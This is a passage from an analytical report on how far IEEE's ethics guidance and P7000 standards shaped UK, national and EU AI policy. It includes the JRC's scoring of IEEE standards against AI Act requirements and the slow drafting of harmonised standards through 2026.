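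Winfield's career makes it even harder to give IEEE sole credit. He told the committee that he had co-organised the working group behind a set of British robotics principles, published in 2011, and had then helped to write BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots. He brought this experience to IEEE and then to Parliament, so ideas that reached the Lords through him may have originated in the British work before IEEE adopted them.

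The hearing complicates the argument that EAD was replaceable because AI4People's other sources contained much the same ideas. People from IEEE had given evidence to the Lords, and the OECD says the Asilomar conference used IEEE documents. These two sources were not fully independent of IEEE, so IEEE's influence could explain some of their agreement with EAD.

### Other national policies

The OECD's 2019 survey gives a rough idea of how visible IEEE was in national policy outside the UK. It describes AI policies in 26 countries, from Argentina to the United States, without mentioning IEEE, EAD or the P7000 series. Most of these accounts are only a few paragraphs long, so they could easily leave out a citation in a strategy's notes or annex. But the same chapter discusses EAD at length elsewhere, so it would probably have mentioned a government that had made EAD central to its policy.

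This is partly because ethics was not the main purpose of these policies. The OECD found that national initiatives generally focused on productivity and competitiveness, through research funding, training and support for companies. France's strategy, for example, set aside €1.5 billion of public money by 2022, although it also made algorithmic transparency a core principle.

Governments that wrote ethical rules often did so through their own bodies. Germany's transport ministry set up an ethics commission that produced 15 rules for self-driving cars in June 2017. Japan convened its own expert conference. Singapore's data protection commission published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, building on a discussion paper and talks among the country's regulators. Australia budgeted about US$367,000 for a planned ethics framework and US$72,000 for a planned roadmap for AI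 standards, with industry matching the second sum. Such a roadmap could naturally refer companies to the P7000 series, but that would not make the standards binding.

Some European governments looked to the EU instead. The Dutch government planned to consider the AI HLEG's discussions when it wrote its strategy. In material published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, Austria described the group's ethics guidelines as the EU-level counterpart to its own national work. EAD could have influenced these countries indirectly through the guidelines, but it had only a limited influence on the guidelines themselves.

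## Have IEEE standards become part of the standards for the EU AI Act?

No IEEE standard had become a harmonised standard for the EU AI Act by late 2026. The EU's Official Journal lists only one harmonised standard for the Act, a European text on quality management. But in 2023, European Commission scientists studied eight IEEE documents closely and recommended using parts of three. The drafting committee works largely in private, so it is hard to tell whether the standards still being written include any of that material.

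### From a request to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act tells providers of high-risk systems what to achieve, such as effective human oversight, but not how to achieve it technically. Harmonised standards supply that detail. According to the European Commission, a standard goes through four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
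2. Experts appointed through national standards bodies draft the text. For AI they work in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
3. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the law.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses to legal requirements.

Only the last step creates a presumption of conformity. From then on, a public authority that doubts a system built to the standard has to show that the system breaks the law. Companies can comply with the law in some other way, but then they have to show that their systems comply.

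IEEE is not one of the three recognised bodies, so it cannot receive a request under the present rules. Neither can the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but the Vienna agreement between ISO and CEN allows a European standard to refer to an ISO text or adopt it whole. The Frankfurt agreement does the same for IEC and CENELEC. The Commission therefore expected most of the material borrowed for the AI Act's standards to come from ISO and IEC.

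These agreements do not guarantee that a text will suit the Act. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief published soon after the Act's adoption in 2024, notes that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of the people affected. IEEE's ethics standards start with those people, so they offered a focus that the ISO and IEC texts often lacked.

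### What the Commission's scientists found

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, reviewed five IEEE standards or drafts and three sets of IEEE certification criteria in *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan et al., 2023). Most were unfinished or unpublished, and IEEE supplied the copies. Two experts independently assessed each document using the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a result. A different group compared the most relevant documents with ISO and IEC work.

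The reviewers also gave each document a score of up to 1 for every legal requirement it helped meet. The score roughly multiplies breadth by depth, so a standard that covered three-quarters of an article at three-quarters of the ideal depth would get about 0.56. The table gives the scores for the four standards from the P7000 series. A dash means the reviewers gave no score.

| AI Act requirement | IEEE 7000 (ethical design) | P7001 (transparency) | P7003 (bias) | IEEE 7010 (well-being) |
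|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency and information to users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 | – |
| Quality management | – | – | – | 0.12 |

The JRC called the scores indicative, and they come from expert judgement, not from tests on real products. It considered any substantial match a very good result, since many of the documents were older than the Commission's proposal for the Act.

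P7001, IEEE's transparency standard, scored only 0.22 on transparency, less than IEEE 7000. Transparency means different things in the Act and in P7001. The Act's article is largely about the instructions that come with a system, including its purpose and limitations. P7001 is mainly about explaining a system's behaviour, and sets increasingly demanding levels of explanation for different audiences, from lay users to accident investigators. It is based on the principle that people should always be able to find out why a system made a particular decision, a principle Alan Winfield had also put to the House of Lords.

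The JRC was wary of P7001's highest levels. Some call for explanations that may be difficult to produce or that depend on experimental methods, and the Act does not require them. The JRC much preferred the guidance on logging, which covers time-stamped inputs, outputs, decisions and internal events. That guidance earned P7001 a 0.75 for record-keeping, the highest score any of the four standards received on any requirement. P7001's logging guidance was therefore more useful to European drafters than the more ambitious principle the standard shares with EAD.

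Much the same happened with well-being, the other idea that sets EAD apart. Under IEEE 7010, developers choose indicators of human well-being, collect data through surveys and other means, and repeat the assessment throughout a system's life. The reviewers thought this might reveal harms that a direct risk assessment had missed. But the Act regulates individual products, and the reviewers found that many of the indicators were better at capturing statistical trends after mass adoption than at measuring one product's risks.

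P7003 had the widest coverage, with scores on five requirements. It deals with where bias comes from, how to build validation datasets, and how to spot proxies for protected characteristics, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. The draft was incomplete, particularly on choosing fairness metrics and on telling justified from unjustified bias. The JRC still recommended looking for ways to use it, because the corresponding ISO/IEC specification seemed much less advanced. This is good evidence of the P7000 series' value to EU regulators, but weaker evidence of EAD's influence, since IEEE's project list does not list an EAD committee as the inspiration for P7003.

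The fifth standard, P2841, is outside the P7000 series and concerns the reliability of deep learning. The reviewers considered it relevant to robustness and cybersecurity but wanted more technical detail.

IEEE's certification criteria, dated December 2019, cover accountability, transparency and bias. They set outcomes that an assessor can check a product against, whereas most of the standards describe a process to follow. The JRC thought the criteria could one day provide a basis for verifying compliance with the Act. The AI HLEG had named IEEE in connection with certification four years earlier. But an IEEE certificate gives no presumption of conformity, so a company with one must still show that it meets the law.

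### How IEEE 7000 works, and what it leaves open

IEEE 7000 is the closest of these standards to a general method for putting ethics into engineering. A design team first works out how and where people will use the planned system. It then consults stakeholders, identifies the values at issue and decides which have priority. The team derives ethical requirements from these values and turns them into technical controls that reduce the risks.

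A company planning software to rank job applicants, for instance, might consult applicants as well as recruiters. If applicants feared unfair rejection, the team could write a requirement that recruiters be able to review any low ranking, then build the screen and records needed for that review. An auditor could later trace the feature back to the applicants' concern.

The JRC liked that traceability. It also found IEEE 7000 more prescriptive and more focused on the product than the other international standards it had reviewed, including those from ISO and IEC. The JRC's 2024 brief lists both among the qualities that standards for the Act should have.

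One of the two main gaps the reviewers identified is that IEEE 7000 mostly covers the early stages, when a team explores and develops a concept, while the Act calls for risk management over a system's whole life. In the example, the company would need another method to check whether the software had begun treating some applicants unfairly a year after its release.

The second gap is harder to fill because IEEE 7000 can accommodate different sets of values and does not assess the ones a company chooses. The standard requires designers to give priority to legal requirements, but a company could follow every step and still fail to address the risks to fundamental rights that concern EU law. An assessor would have to examine the company's values as well as its paperwork. Neutrality about values is useful to an organisation that wants engineers in many countries to use its standard, but the EU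 needs one tied to European law.

### What happened to the recommendations

The 2023 study was advice to the people planning JTC 21's work and did not adopt any standards. It carries the usual notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Soler Garrido and colleagues suggested that JTC 21 could include P7003 and the logging parts of P7001 in a planned standard on trustworthiness, and could supplement IEEE 7000 with its own work on risk. They encouraged European drafters to "explore formulas" for using IEEE's work, which suggests there was no ready-made way to do it.

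ISO, IEC and IEEE have since jointly issued IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022, which gives it a possible route to European adoption. The JRC had expected that adoption by ISO and IEC would make this step easier. However, the joint standard belongs to a series on systems and software engineering, not to the work of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. CEN would still have to adopt it, and the standard's neutrality about values would remain a problem.

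IEEE also completed the two drafts, publishing them as IEEE 7001-2021 and IEEE 7003-2024. IEEE 7003, the bias standard, came late for JTC 21, which was already drafting its own texts by 2024. The
 earlier draft, P7003, had the advantage of being ahead of the ISO/IEC work.

CEN and CENELEC can work from IEEE texts. Their 2023 workshop agreement on age-appropriate digital services, CWA 18016, builds on IEEE 2089, a standard outside the P7000 series. But a workshop agreement is less formal and quicker to produce than a European standard, and this one gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

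The JRC's later publications show that the subjects IEEE's standards address remained relevant. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that the international standards JTC 21 was considering only partly covered the Act's requirements. In the 2024 brief, the JRC still wanted standards to deal with unwanted bias in datasets, among other matters that existing ISO/IEC work did not cover. On transparency, however, it suggested building on a forthcoming ISO/IEC taxonomy, and it named ISO and IEC as the organisations whose work European bodies could adopt to save time.

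Outsiders can hardly tell whether JTC 21 took up the advice about IEEE. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to be shared outside the bodies involved, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that even the internal membership list gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. JTC 21 has no published list like those that made it possible to identify people from IEEE in the AI HLEG and the OECD's expert group. A formal reference to an IEEE standard should be visible when a draft goes out for public comment, but an idea that an expert brought from an IEEE working group might never be identified.

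### The position in late 2026

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. It updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, transparency and human oversight.

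Part of the delay came from disagreement within JTC 21 about what new standards were needed and how much each should cover. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because the standards were late. Duties for high-risk systems in listed fields will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into already regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

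The first harmonised standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that its reference had been published in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The rest were still in development that month. EN 18286 is weak evidence of IEEE's prospects, because quality management was the requirement on which IEEE had least to offer. Only IEEE 7010 scored on it, at 0.12. The standards on risk management, data and logging will be better evidence.

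### Should standards bodies decide questions of rights?

Most people are happy to let engineers set the standard for an electrical plug, but a standard on bias may have to settle how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable. A technical committee that sets such a limit has made a decision about discrimination. If the committee describes only a process, as in IEEE 7000, each company makes that decision itself.

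The JRC's 2024 brief takes a position between the two, saying that standards cannot prescribe a remedy for every system but should set explicit criteria and priorities for the company's choices. The Commission's checklist for assessing standards likewise says that their wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Explicit criteria make compliance easier to verify. They also give the drafters more power, which makes the choice of drafters more important.

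Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission supervises this work. The group relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argued that the drafting should therefore be open too. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public, and a better balance of interests. It did not ask the EU to take questions of rights away from standards bodies.

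The European Commission replied in February 2026 that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that it may check whether the result complies with the law but may not interfere with the technical content. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. The Commission also said that the court's ruling on access did not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a published standard.

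The Commission also disputed the claim of industry dominance. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the "independents" may well include consultants, and the group had complained that consultants' clients were undisclosed. A head count also does not show who has the time to write the text. The Commission's better evidence was that an association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management and the European trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

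The legal argument about drafts is less settled than the reply implies. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the court had not ruled on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found no maladministration because the Commission keeps standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. The Ombudsman still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The decision was about supervision and leaves open whether a standard is the right place to settle a question of discrimination.

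Using more IEEE material would not resolve this dispute. Commission officials can comment on a JTC 21 draft while experts are writing it, but a finished IEEE standard would reach them with many of the choices already made.

A reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 could change IEEE's position. The current rules have adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). Under the proposal, other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, explains that the Commission could send requests to them directly and that they would have to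 publish a list of everyone who took part in developing each standard. IEEE would be a plausible candidate for such requests. But Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal, and CEN and CENELEC are already responsible for writing the standards for high-risk AI that companies will need by December 2027.
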